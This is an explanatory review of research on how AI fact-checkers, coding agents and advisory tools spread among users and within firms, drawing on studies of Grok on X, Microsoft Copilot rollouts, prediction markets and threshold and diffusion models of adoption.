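Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, according to *@Grok Is This True?*, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants were told which bot had written the fact-check, their responses divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. The experiment measured what people believed after reading a fact-check, so it can't show whether they would use either bot themselves.

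### How accurate the bots are

For the newest version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok-3 was about as good as a professional, but the measure is imprecise because the professionals disagreed so often.

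The February version was less favourable. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly rather than through X did better than the bot. The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false.

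Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts labelled misleading in community notes. In the newer data from Wack and Warren, Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of these verdicts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, though two AI systems can make the same mistake.

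Grok has been particularly weak on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. During the 2026 war, ASL19 found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes identified them correctly with the help of professional fact-checks. Mantzarlis advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story, although he thinks it may be right more often than wrong overall. Grok was therefore probably least reliable during the events when the most people used it.

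Tests of general chatbots in August 2026 had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots debunked most of the false stories and did better than both search engines and the AI summaries above search results. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections. Neither result applies directly to the bots on X, because the same model can perform differently there.

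Grok's answers often give users little help in judging them. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The lottery experiment suggests that people wait for others when they can't check a tool's quality. If so, the lack of sources should make users slower to rely on Grok, though it may not make them slower to try it.

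### Three explanations for the same facts

One example may be enough to prompt someone to tag a bot. A reader who sees "@grok is this true?" once knows what to type, and trying it takes a few seconds. Since the typical answer gets so few views, it seems unlikely that most users had seen several friends tag Grok before they tried it. But they could have seen several strangers do so under popular posts, or seen nobody do it.

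The partisan divide in Grok use looks more like reinforcement, but there are other possible explanations. If Republicans wait until several people they trust use Grok, it should catch on mainly where many Republicans follow one another. Adoption after a single contact would produce the same divide if people mostly see posts from their own side, and so would homophily. In the survey experiment, Grok's name alone divided people by party, without the example of other users. If Republicans both see more Grok tags and need less persuading, pooled data could also suggest reinforcement where there is none.

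A third possibility is that people tag Grok because X promoted it and news events raised questions they wanted answered. This would explain the surges after the promotional video and the attack on Iran. Many early users may also have already wanted claims checked. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that compared activity on community notes with its trend before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the trend predicted. Some of them may have switched to Grok because it was faster. This third explanation doesn't account for why so many people chose to ask in public when the button and the tab were also available.

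All three processes could operate at once. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) used machine learning to classify why people left Twitter for another platform. It attributed about two-thirds of the moves to simple contagion, but up to 60% to outside events on some days. People who were less invested in Twitter responded more often to events and to several contacts. As with the hashtag study, nobody can check these labels against people's real reasons. Still, the results suggest that an analysis of Grok should allow for events as well as both kinds of contagion.

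None of the Grok studies can separate the explanations, because they include only people who tagged a bot, not those who saw an example and did nothing. The studies record how many views an answer got but not who the viewers were. Most also rely on samples, which usually miss a user's first tag. The full count by Renault and colleagues could show when many users first asked for a fact-check in English, but not what they had seen beforehand.

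### An experiment X could run

X could find out whether tagging AI fact-checking bots spreads like a simple or complex contagion, because it decides which replies each user sees. It could record each time someone else's tag of a bot appeared on a user's screen before that user first tagged one. The record would have to include users who never tagged one, and show whether each tag came from a friend or a stranger.

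Such a record wouldn't be enough by itself, because people who read a lot of political arguments see more tags and also have more claims to check. X would have to randomize exposure, for example by moving Grok exchanges up or down in the threads that randomly chosen users read. The participants should be people who have never tagged a bot. Suppose 0.5% of those who see no tags for a month start tagging anyway, because of the news or an advertisement, and seeing one tag raises this to 1.5%. If each tag acts independently, the expected rates are as follows.

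| Tags shown in a month | Share who start tagging if each tag acts independently |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| One | 1.5% |
| Two from the same person | 2.5% |
| Two from different people | 2.5% |

The benchmark for two tags comes from the formula

1 − (1 − r₁)² / (1 − r₀),

where r₀ is the share who start tagging after seeing none and r₁ the share after seeing one. If 4% started after seeing two different people tag Grok, but only 2.5% after seeing one person do it twice, that would be good evidence that people respond to the number of users. If both rates were 4%, repetition would be the likelier explanation. With 4,000 people in each group, the experiment would distinguish a true rate of 4% from the benchmark about 85% of the time, and X could easily supply many more.

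X should also count private questions to Grok, because someone might discover Grok when another user tags it publicly and then ask it questions privately. X should check who is still using Grok three months later, and repeat the comparison with friends and strangers, and with people from the user's own party and the other party.

Without X's cooperation, researchers could still study what happened after X restricted tagging Grok to subscribers in March 2026. Subscribers who mostly followed non-subscribers would then have seen fewer successful examples from people they knew. If examples matter, these subscribers should have been less likely to start tagging Grok after the change than subscribers who mostly followed other subscribers. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment because the attack on Iran had come only twelve days earlier, and the two groups may have differed in how closely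 they followed the war.

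## Uptake of AI assistants and forecasting tools at work

Studies of Grok on X include only people who used it. Employers also know who could have used a tool but didn't, and who works with whom. The largest dataset of this kind comes from Microsoft and covers Copilot CLI, a coding agent that takes typed commands from engineers, then writes and runs code largely on its own. Copilot CLI is not an advisory tool, but no comparable dataset seems to exist for one.

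### First use of a coding agent at Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft's software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. They excluded engineers who had used Copilot CLI before January and those who had access to Claude Code, a rival agent. All the remaining engineers had access to Copilot CLI.

For each week, the model estimates the odds that an engineer who has never used the tool opens it. Engineers leave the data after their first use. The model compares people within the same week and the same broad division, so a company-wide announcement can't by itself make colleagues look influential. It also adjusts for seniority, years at the company, how much code each engineer had been producing, and use of the older Copilot inside code editors.

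Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured three kinds of exposure, each over the previous 14 days. They calculated the share of an engineer's reviewers who had used the tool, counting as a reviewer anyone who had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer. They did the same for "skip-level peers", engineers with the same manager's manager. They also recorded whether the engineer's manager had used the tool. The table compares engineers at the highest level of each measure with engineers who had no exposure of that kind.

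| Who had used the tool | Odds of first use | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of reviewers | 54% higher | Similar increase |
| At least a quarter of skip-level peers | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| Direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an engineer with no exposure has a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week. That chance would be 7.5% if a quarter of their reviewers used it, 8.7% if their manager did, and 14.3% if a quarter of their skip-level peers did.

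Skip-level peers were the strongest predictor of first use. The odds of trying the new tool were 83% higher for frequent users of the older Copilot than for people who had never used it, and 34% higher for the most productive engineers than for those who had produced no code. Years at the company barely predicted first use.

### One colleague or several

A simple contagion also predicts that the odds of adoption rise as more peers use the tool. Suppose an engineer has 20 skip-level peers, five of whom use the tool, and each of the five gives the engineer an independent 2% chance of trying it that week, on top of a 5% baseline chance. The engineer's chance is then 14.1%, and the odds are 213% higher than without those peers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found almost exactly this increase, which the example produces without any reinforcement.

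They also grouped exposure by share (none, up to 10%, 10% to 25%, and more), which hides how many contacts used the tool. An engineer who trades reviews with three people enters the top group as soon as one of them uses the tool, while an engineer with 40 skip-level peers needs ten users. The top group can therefore include people with only one contact who uses the tool, so comparing the groups can't show what a second such contact adds.

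The difference in group size could also explain why distant colleagues seem to matter more than close ones. Suppose a quarter of Ben's reviewers is one person and a quarter of his skip-level peers is ten. The same figures then imply that the reviewer has a 2.6% chance of persuading him and each of the ten peers has about a 1% chance. The reviewer would be more persuasive individually, which would fit the coupon experiment's finding about shared friends. These group sizes are invented, but they show why it is hard to infer individual influence from the percentages.

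### Influence, similarity and instructions

Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that they can't separate influence from homophily, since engineers under one senior manager often work on the same product.

Instructions from managers could also explain some of the apparent peer influence. The model compares people within broad divisions, but a senior manager may run only a small part of one. If that manager tells sixty engineers to try the tool by the end of March, those who put it off will see more and more users around them, then try it because they were told to. The study's largest figure, 216%, is therefore the one that instructions are most likely to have inflated. The trade publication LeadDev interprets it as a sign that engineers learn what their organisation values from peers under the same manager. If so, having many users under one manager would make the tool more legitimate, whether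 or not any of them recommended it.

The researchers also didn't record whether anyone saw a colleague use the tool. Copilot CLI runs on the user's own screen, so an engineer could sit beside a daily user without knowing it, but might find out from what the tool produces. In a survey of people who had attended an internal training day, engineers described using such agents to update documentation and build tools for their teams. Murphy-Hill and colleagues sensibly advise companies to make use visible, but they didn't compare visible use with hidden use.

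### Trying the tool and keeping it

Engineers counted as retained if they used the tool on at least five of the first 14 days. Use by skip-level peers and managers was linked much less strongly to an engineer's retention than to first use, while use by reviewers was linked about equally to both. People who review each other's code may help each other past early problems, or their work may be so similar that the tool suits all of them or none.

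Engineers who had used the older Copilot were more likely to try the new tool but had 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because they had a familiar tool to go back to. People who already ask an ordinary chatbot their questions could easily do the same with a specialised fact-checker, trying it readily but soon returning to the chatbot.

Staying with the tool was associated with peers' use as well as with engineers' own productivity. Engineers with many skip-level peers on the tool had 66% higher odds of staying than those with none, while the most productive engineers had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had produced no code. Daniel Russo's summary, quoted by LeadDev, that "Trying is social; staying is about fit" is therefore a little too simple. Two weeks is also a short time for judging whether engineers have formed a habit.

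*Safety First* (2026) found that employees who felt more able to take risks at work without being punished for mistakes were more likely to have adopted AI. Each one-point increase in this feeling was associated with 30% higher odds of adoption. Among adopters, the feeling did not predict how often they used AI or how long they had been using it.

### When a lottery decides who gets the tool

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails and documents and summarises meetings. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave licences to a random half.

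More than 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once in six months, so colleagues could have had little effect on whether someone tried it. Workers differed mainly in how often they used it. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and later settled at about 37%.

Having coworkers with a licence made very little difference to how often people used Copilot. By the largest estimate, a worker with the typical share of licensed coworkers (11.9%) used it in 0.65 percentage points more weeks than a worker with none, or one extra week every three years. The firm mattered far more. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another, and firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation between individuals, compared with 4.5% for industry.

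This is weaker evidence against peer influence than it looks, because the lottery decided only who got a licence, not how many licensed coworkers each person had. That comparison is therefore no better protected against hidden differences than Microsoft's later one. The typical worker also had only one close coworker with a licence, and even workers with more than the typical share usually had only two. Some of those coworkers will have ignored Copilot. The experiment makes a large effect from one licensed coworker unlikely, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a third or fourth.

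The two products also reached people differently. Microsoft 365 Copilot appeared inside programs that workers already had open, and those workers had volunteered for a study of it. The engineers had to open Copilot CLI themselves. People may need to see colleagues use a tool mainly when it isn't built into software they already use.

### What employers add

Dillon and colleagues couldn't tell why firms differed so much, though they mention training and management as possible reasons. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) measured some employer practices by surveying about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, lawyers and teachers.

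| | Employer doesn't encourage chatbots | Employer encourages them |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% |
| Use one daily | 8% | 21% |

Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use were less than twice as likely to have tried chatbots as other workers, but more than two and a half times as likely to use them daily. Encouragement was not randomly assigned, but the results held when Humlum and Vestergaard controlled for the firm's age, size and productivity and for each worker's mix of tasks. They also held when coworkers, rather than the workers themselves, reported the employer's policy, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts simply noticed more encouragement. Employers might still have begun encouraging chatbots because their staff already liked them.

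The 47% measures how far chatbots spread without employers' encouragement. The other 36 points may not be due to employers' influence alone. For example, if an employer's memo persuades Ana and Chloe to use chatbots, Ben sees two users, and he may adopt one more because of them than because of the memo.

American data show a similar pattern for regular use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed surveys of more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Using AI could also be what makes people aware of the strategy, since someone who uses it every day has more reason to know about it. Managers' example may also help. GeekWire's *Microsoft's new research finds an AI paradox holding companies back* describes a study of 1,800 workers.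 Those whose managers visibly used AI reported getting more value from it and trusting AI agents more.

Makridis also found that growth since 2024 has come mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, and much less from new users. So for general AI tools at work, first use is becoming less important than the move from occasional to frequent use.

The *New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a review of research from Microsoft and elsewhere, notes that workers can be reluctant to adopt tools imposed from above, particularly if the tools put efficiency ahead of quality. If an employer mandates a tool, workers may therefore log in without relying on it.

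### What workers say about their colleagues

The evidence is mixed on how much colleagues influence AI adoption. Process Excellence Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more* reports that 88% of the heaviest AI users called their peers highly influential, compared with 50% of the lightest users. Butler and colleagues cite a review which found that norms learned from leaders and peers affected people's intention to use AI. But *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (2024) found that social influence did not significantly predict whether software engineers intended to use language models.

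*Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) suggests that such conflicts arise because a survey captures only a snapshot of how a team behaves. The questions may also hide peer influence. If Ben uses a tool because Ana showed him it was useful, a survey will attribute his choice to the tool's usefulness. Heavy users may also call their peers influential simply because they often discuss AI with them. These surveys are therefore weak evidence for or against peer influence, and they can't show how many colleagues it takes to persuade someone to adopt a tool.

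In one study of advice, *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants imagined being a new consultant who needs help with a market analysis, can ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and first looks at what others do. Colleagues' norms and supervisors' norms had comparable effects on how much regret participants expected to feel. The paper also cites a 2018 finding that seeing others use an AI system increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Imagined regret is very different from a real decision at work, but both results suggest that Ben might respond to his colleagues' use of an adviser even if he knew its accuracy figures.

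### Who uses AI for decisions and forecasts

Official statistics hardly distinguish decision tools from other AI. As *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) explains, the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey has a single yes-or-no question about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney among its examples. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten emails once a month and someone who follows its advice on loans every day could both answer yes.

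Conversation records are a little more informative. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classified more than 100,000 chats in Microsoft 365 Copilot and found that 49% supported cognitive work, such as analysing information, evaluating options and solving problems. An unknown share of those chats involved advice on decisions. The figure also counts chats, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

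There don't seem to be public figures on how many companies or government agencies use AI forecasts, how they started, or how many have stopped. AI forecasters are easiest to observe on sites such as Metaculus, where developers enter their bots in tournaments. But the number of bots in a tournament measures how many people build forecasters, not how many change a plan because of a forecast. Firms that sell AI forecasts, such as FutureSearch, presumably know who their customers are and could ask them who recommended the product.

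### The precedent of prediction markets

Internal company prediction markets are the best historical comparison for AI forecasting tools. Employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product ships by June, and the price serves as a forecast. As with an AI forecaster's predictions, anyone can check the forecast later, and no manager has approved it.

Corporate prediction markets have often forecast well. Google started one in 2005. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined those at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz nevertheless describe businesses as slow to use such markets for decisions.

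The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for decades, attributes companies' reluctance to adopt them to the interests of managers. A manager whose project misses its deadline can't easily claim that nobody could have known if the market had put the chance of success at 20% for months. On this account, accuracy makes a forecasting tool less welcome to some of the people who would have to adopt it, and more users among their staff would increase the threat. Hanson's explanation is hard to test, but it fits the fact that companies could run these markets successfully and still not act on them.

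Governments had similar trouble. The Pentagon cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003, before trading began, after senators attacked it as a way of betting on terrorism. Accuracy played no part in the decision. American intelligence agencies later ran an internal market from 2010 to 2020. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that it had been more accurate than the agencies' written analyses, though the psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell. The analyses mostly expressed likelihood in words, so readers had to guess the intended probabilities. The agencies closed the market despite the 2018 finding. One likely obstacle is that a market price comes without reasons, so an analyst can't easily defend it to a minister or a general.

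These cases suggest that people can take part in forecasting without anyone relying on the forecasts. Counting an AI forecaster's users could mislead in the same way. If forty analysts consult it and the director never does, first use has spread widely, but the organisation still makes decisions the same way.

AI forecasters avoid some of the problems of company prediction markets. They can give reasons along with a probability, they don't need dozens of employees to trade, and a manager can consult one in private. A manager who fears embarrassment might welcome a warning that nobody else sees. But colleagues can't copy what they don't see, so an AI forecaster could be useful to many managers and still not spread from one to another.

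### From code to forecasts

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. An engineer can usually run an agent's code within minutes and see whether it works, so she can form her own opinion of the agent in an afternoon. When she recommends it to a colleague, she knows something about its quality.

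Ana would need far longer to judge a forecasting tool. Suppose hers answers about 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a mediocre one about 60%. She would need about 140 questions with known answers to have an 80% chance of telling that hers is better, by the usual statistical standard. If she asks one question a week and each takes six months to resolve, this would take a little over three years. Until then, her continued use mainly shows that she finds the forecasts plausible or convenient.

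The Microsoft findings on first use probably carry over best to forecasting tools. Trying a forecasting tool takes no longer than trying a coding agent, and in both cases people may want to know that colleagues think it worth the effort. The findings on retention are much less useful. Engineers could drop Copilot CLI within two weeks because it didn't suit their work, but two weeks of using a forecasting tool gives people little evidence of whether it is good. Colleagues' opinions could therefore affect continued use of a forecasting tool more than they affected continued use of the coding agent, unless the tool has a published record.

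Acting on a forecast also tends to involve other people. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, regular users of Copilot spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, which they could reorganise by themselves, but no less time in meetings, where colleagues would have had to change their habits too. Ben can likewise consult a forecasting tool by himself, but to delay a product launch because of its forecast, he would have to convince several people who may never have used it. One enthusiastic colleague could be enough to get him to ask the tool a question, but a team may not act on the answer until several of its members take the tool seriously.

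## When adoption keeps growing without further promotion

If each member of a team waits for several others to take a forecasting tool seriously before using it, the team may never start, even if most members would be glad to use it. The outcome depends on how many people will go first, how many will follow them, and how many will follow those. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how to calculate the number of people who eventually join in.

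### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to somebody who waits for 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody who waits for two rioters replaces the person who waits for one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

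To find the outcome for any group, we need to know what share of people have a threshold at or below each level of use. This is the cumulative distribution of thresholds, F. If a share r of the group uses a tool now, the share who will use it in the next round is

F(r).

Adoption stops growing at the equilibrium, the first level r where F(r) = r, because everyone who would adopt at that level already has.

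The average threshold is a poor guide to whether adoption will keep growing. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are close together, at most about six people riot. Once their standard deviation passes about 12, nearly everyone does, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest. A company that surveyed its staff and published only their average willingness to use an AI adviser would miss how much that willingness varies.

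### A firm where use stalls at 15%

Suppose a firm of 1,000 people has a dashboard that shows everyone what share of staff currently uses an AI adviser. The staff fall into five groups.

| Share of staff | Adopt once overall use reaches | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adopt regardless | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 15% | 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% | 70% |
| 30% | Never adopt | 70% |

The first group adopts and the second follows, which brings use to 15%. The third group won't adopt until use reaches 20%, so use stalls, even though 70% of staff would use the adviser if enough others did.

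The firm now persuades another 5% of all staff (50 people) to start, choosing them from the fourth group, which waits until use reaches 35%. Use rises to 20%, so the third group joins and brings it to 35%. The rest of the fourth group then joins, and use reaches 70%. The 50 people have brought in 500 others. If the firm had persuaded only 40 people (4%), use would have stayed at 19% because nobody else would have joined.

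Early users who quit can undo the gain. The 50 seeds would not choose the adviser on their own until use reached 35%, and it is only 20%, so the firm has to support them until it gets there. If one of them quits before the third group responds, use drops to 19.9% and the process stops. If they all quit just as the third group joins, use settles at 30% instead of 70%. A workshop that gets 50 people to log in once would therefore not be enough. For the same reason, if many people on X do tag Grok only once, the number who have ever tagged it is a poor measure of how close it is to a critical mass.

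Real staff don't respond to such exact figures, and most see their own colleagues better than they see the whole firm. Granovetter considered a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have. If this person counts friends double and 15 of their 20 friends have joined, the share of rioters seems to be 52.5%, and the person joins. When people respond only to their contacts, the shape of the network also matters, as in Watts's cascades.

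Luck can also greatly affect how far adoption spreads. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In more than half of these crowds, either nobody riots or only one person does, because somebody with a crucial low threshold happens to be absent. Two firms that hire from the same pool could therefore end up with very different levels of AI use. This may explain some of the wide variation between firms in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, though nobody measured thresholds there.

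### Growth through single contacts

A simple contagion has no critical mass of this kind. It keeps growing if each adopter brings in more than one other person on average. Suppose each user shows the adviser to ten people who don't have it and persuades 8% of them, for an average of 0.8 new users. A hundred seeds then bring in 80 people, who bring in 64, and so on until about 500 people have adopted, including the seeds. Two hundred seeds would double the total to about 1,000, but at this rate adoption eventually stops growing however many seeds there are.

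If each user instead persuades 12% of the ten people, they bring in 1.2 others on average, and use can grow from a very small start until few people are left to persuade. A company whose adviser spreads this way should therefore try to make it more persuasive or visible, or keep its users longer.

Marketers often use the Bass model to separate outside promotion from influence between people. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. If A is the share of people who have adopted, new adoptions occur at the rate

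(1 − A)(p + qA).

The first bracket is the share of people who haven't adopted yet. In the second, p is the effect of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the effect of people who have already adopted. Suppose p is 1% a month and q is 30%. At launch, 1% of staff adopt in a month, all because of promotion. Once 10% have adopted, the monthly rate among the rest is 4%, with 1% from promotion and 3% from colleagues. If the firm stopped promoting the adviser then, growth would slow by a quarter but continue.

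Bass modelled first purchases, so nobody in his model quits, and even weak influence between people (q) eventually brings in everyone. But people can easily drop an AI adviser. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a version of his model in which a share μ of users stop in each period. Without promotion, use can grow from a low level only if q is greater than μ. The ratio q/μ is the number of people each early user brings in before quitting.

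If q is 30% a month and 10% of users quit each month, each early user brings in three others, and use levels off at two-thirds of staff. If 40% quit each month, each early user brings in only 0.75 others. Promotion at the rate above would hold use at about 8% of staff, and use would dwindle to nothing once promotion stopped. The firm's dashboard would show growth in both cases during the first few months.

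Researchers usually estimate q, the Bass model's imitation coefficient, by fitting the model to a growth curve, so q is no better evidence of personal influence than the curve itself. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a few formal models of how AI spreads. One covers more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but none of those it lists is about AI advisory tools. A firm could learn more by stopping promotion in randomly chosen offices and checking whether people there still adopt the adviser and keep using it.

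### What a default can do

Turning an adviser on by default could bring it to a critical mass that seeding would not reach. Suppose the firm of 1,000 does this in a program that everyone already uses, and 40% of staff start using the adviser regularly. Training 40 people would not have led anyone else to adopt it, but 40% is enough for everyone who was waiting for 35% of staff to use it. Use therefore rises to 70%, and in Granovetter's model it stays there even if the firm later removes the default.

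Defaults can have lasting effects on what people use. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with 2,354 American users of desktop search engines. When they asked Google users to choose a default and helped them set it, only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. Nobody told these people to switch back or to stay. After two months, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing, or about 37% of everyone who got the offer.

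In an exit survey, 38% of those who had stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Their staying had no obvious connection to other people, since using a search engine is as private as using most chatbots. A default could therefore keep use of an AI adviser high without any contagion.

The default can persuade people who are waiting for others only if they notice their colleagues using the adviser and give that use some weight. If Ben knows that Ana's adviser was on by default, he learns less about its quality from her use than if she had sought it out. So a default should work better on people who are waiting for AI use to look normal than on people who are waiting for evidence that the adviser is good.

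### Committed minorities and the 25% figure

People often put the critical mass at about a quarter of a group. The best-known evidence comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face on the screen. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

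The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of people adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, only the larger minority succeeded.

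This is good evidence that a tipping point can exist, but ten groups are too few to locate it precisely. Centola and colleagues also say that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the critical mass is smaller if people remember fewer past rounds, because they abandon the old name more readily.

Other experiments have moved the tipping point by changing what people stood to gain. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. The students repeatedly chose blue or green and paid a penalty if their choice differed from a random partner's. The penalty was higher when more of the group chose the other colour. Blue paid better at first, so every group settled on it. Over time, green began to pay better for more and more students, until the whole group would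 have gained by switching.

The researchers calculated the share of people who had to switch before the rest had reason to follow:

tipping threshold = 50% − 50% × (benefit of the preferred colour ÷ maximum penalty).

The researchers chose payments that put this threshold at 23%, 30% or 43%. Five of six groups switched to green at 23%, all six did at 30%, and none did at 43%. When students set the penalty themselves, they made it so high that only one group in six switched.

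With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups switched after a poll in which members voted on which colour they preferred. If Ben's colleagues would all like to use an AI adviser openly but each expects the others to disapprove, a staff poll might help more than another round of training.

Under the formula, the tipping threshold depends on the penalty and the benefit, so these experiments give no fixed percentage for an AI adviser. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 40% when the benefit is 2, 20% when it is 6, and zero when it is 10. At zero, people switch without waiting for anyone else. Unlike a name for a face, a fact-checker is useful even to someone who uses it alone, and that person often faces no penalty.

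A team that has to choose one fact-checker to settle its disputes is closer to the experiments, but its members might be less stubborn than the confederates, who never gave up. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes simulations in which people adopt whatever most of their neighbours have been doing, while a committed minority moves around the network. In many versions, the minority eventually converted everyone, and its size affected only how long this took. A percentage therefore means little unless we also know how long the early users will persist and whom they will meet.

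### Whether the better adviser wins

An AI adviser can keep gaining users without further promotion even if it isn't trustworthy. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the classic experiment on popularity and quality, in which 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

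Because all eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, the researchers could see how much success depended on chance. Showing download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs judged best by people who couldn't see the counts seldom did badly, and those judged worst seldom did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

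*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs with false popularity later became truly popular.

An AI adviser could benefit from early luck in the same way, especially on a site that lists tools by number of users. The comparison with songs may even be too optimistic. A song is good if people like it, so independent listeners are fair judges, but people who choose an adviser independently may prefer one that flatters them or always sounds certain. The most popular adviser would then not be the most accurate one, even without social influence.

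Waiting for others can still favour the better tool if the first users judge it for themselves. Suppose again that a colleague has a 60% chance of adopting a good fact-checker and a 30% chance of adopting a bad one. If Ben adopts only when the first two colleagues to try it both adopt it, he adopts a good tool 36% of the time and a bad one 9%. He avoids most bad tools but also misses 64% of the good ones. Anyone who then copies him adds no new evidence, so further reinforcement only amplifies what the first few users decided.

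### Rival advisers

A new adviser usually has to compete with a chatbot that people already use. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found in browsing data from American households that most people who used a chatbot other than ChatGPT had tried ChatGPT first.

People can also keep two advisers, which makes it easier for a better one to start spreading. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) simulates competition between an established product and a newcomer. People add the second product after enough encounters with it in a limited time, and they drop whichever one they then use too little. Starting from the same small group of users, the newcomer could replace the old product quickly, share the market with it for a long time, seem to fail before suddenly taking over, or remain marginal. The outcome depended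 on how hard the products were to learn and keep using, which one people preferred when they had both, and whether people with both taught others.

A new tool may therefore have a low market share because few people have tried it, in which case its maker needs more first users. But the share may also be low because many people tried it and went back to ChatGPT, and then more seeding would mostly produce more people who quit.

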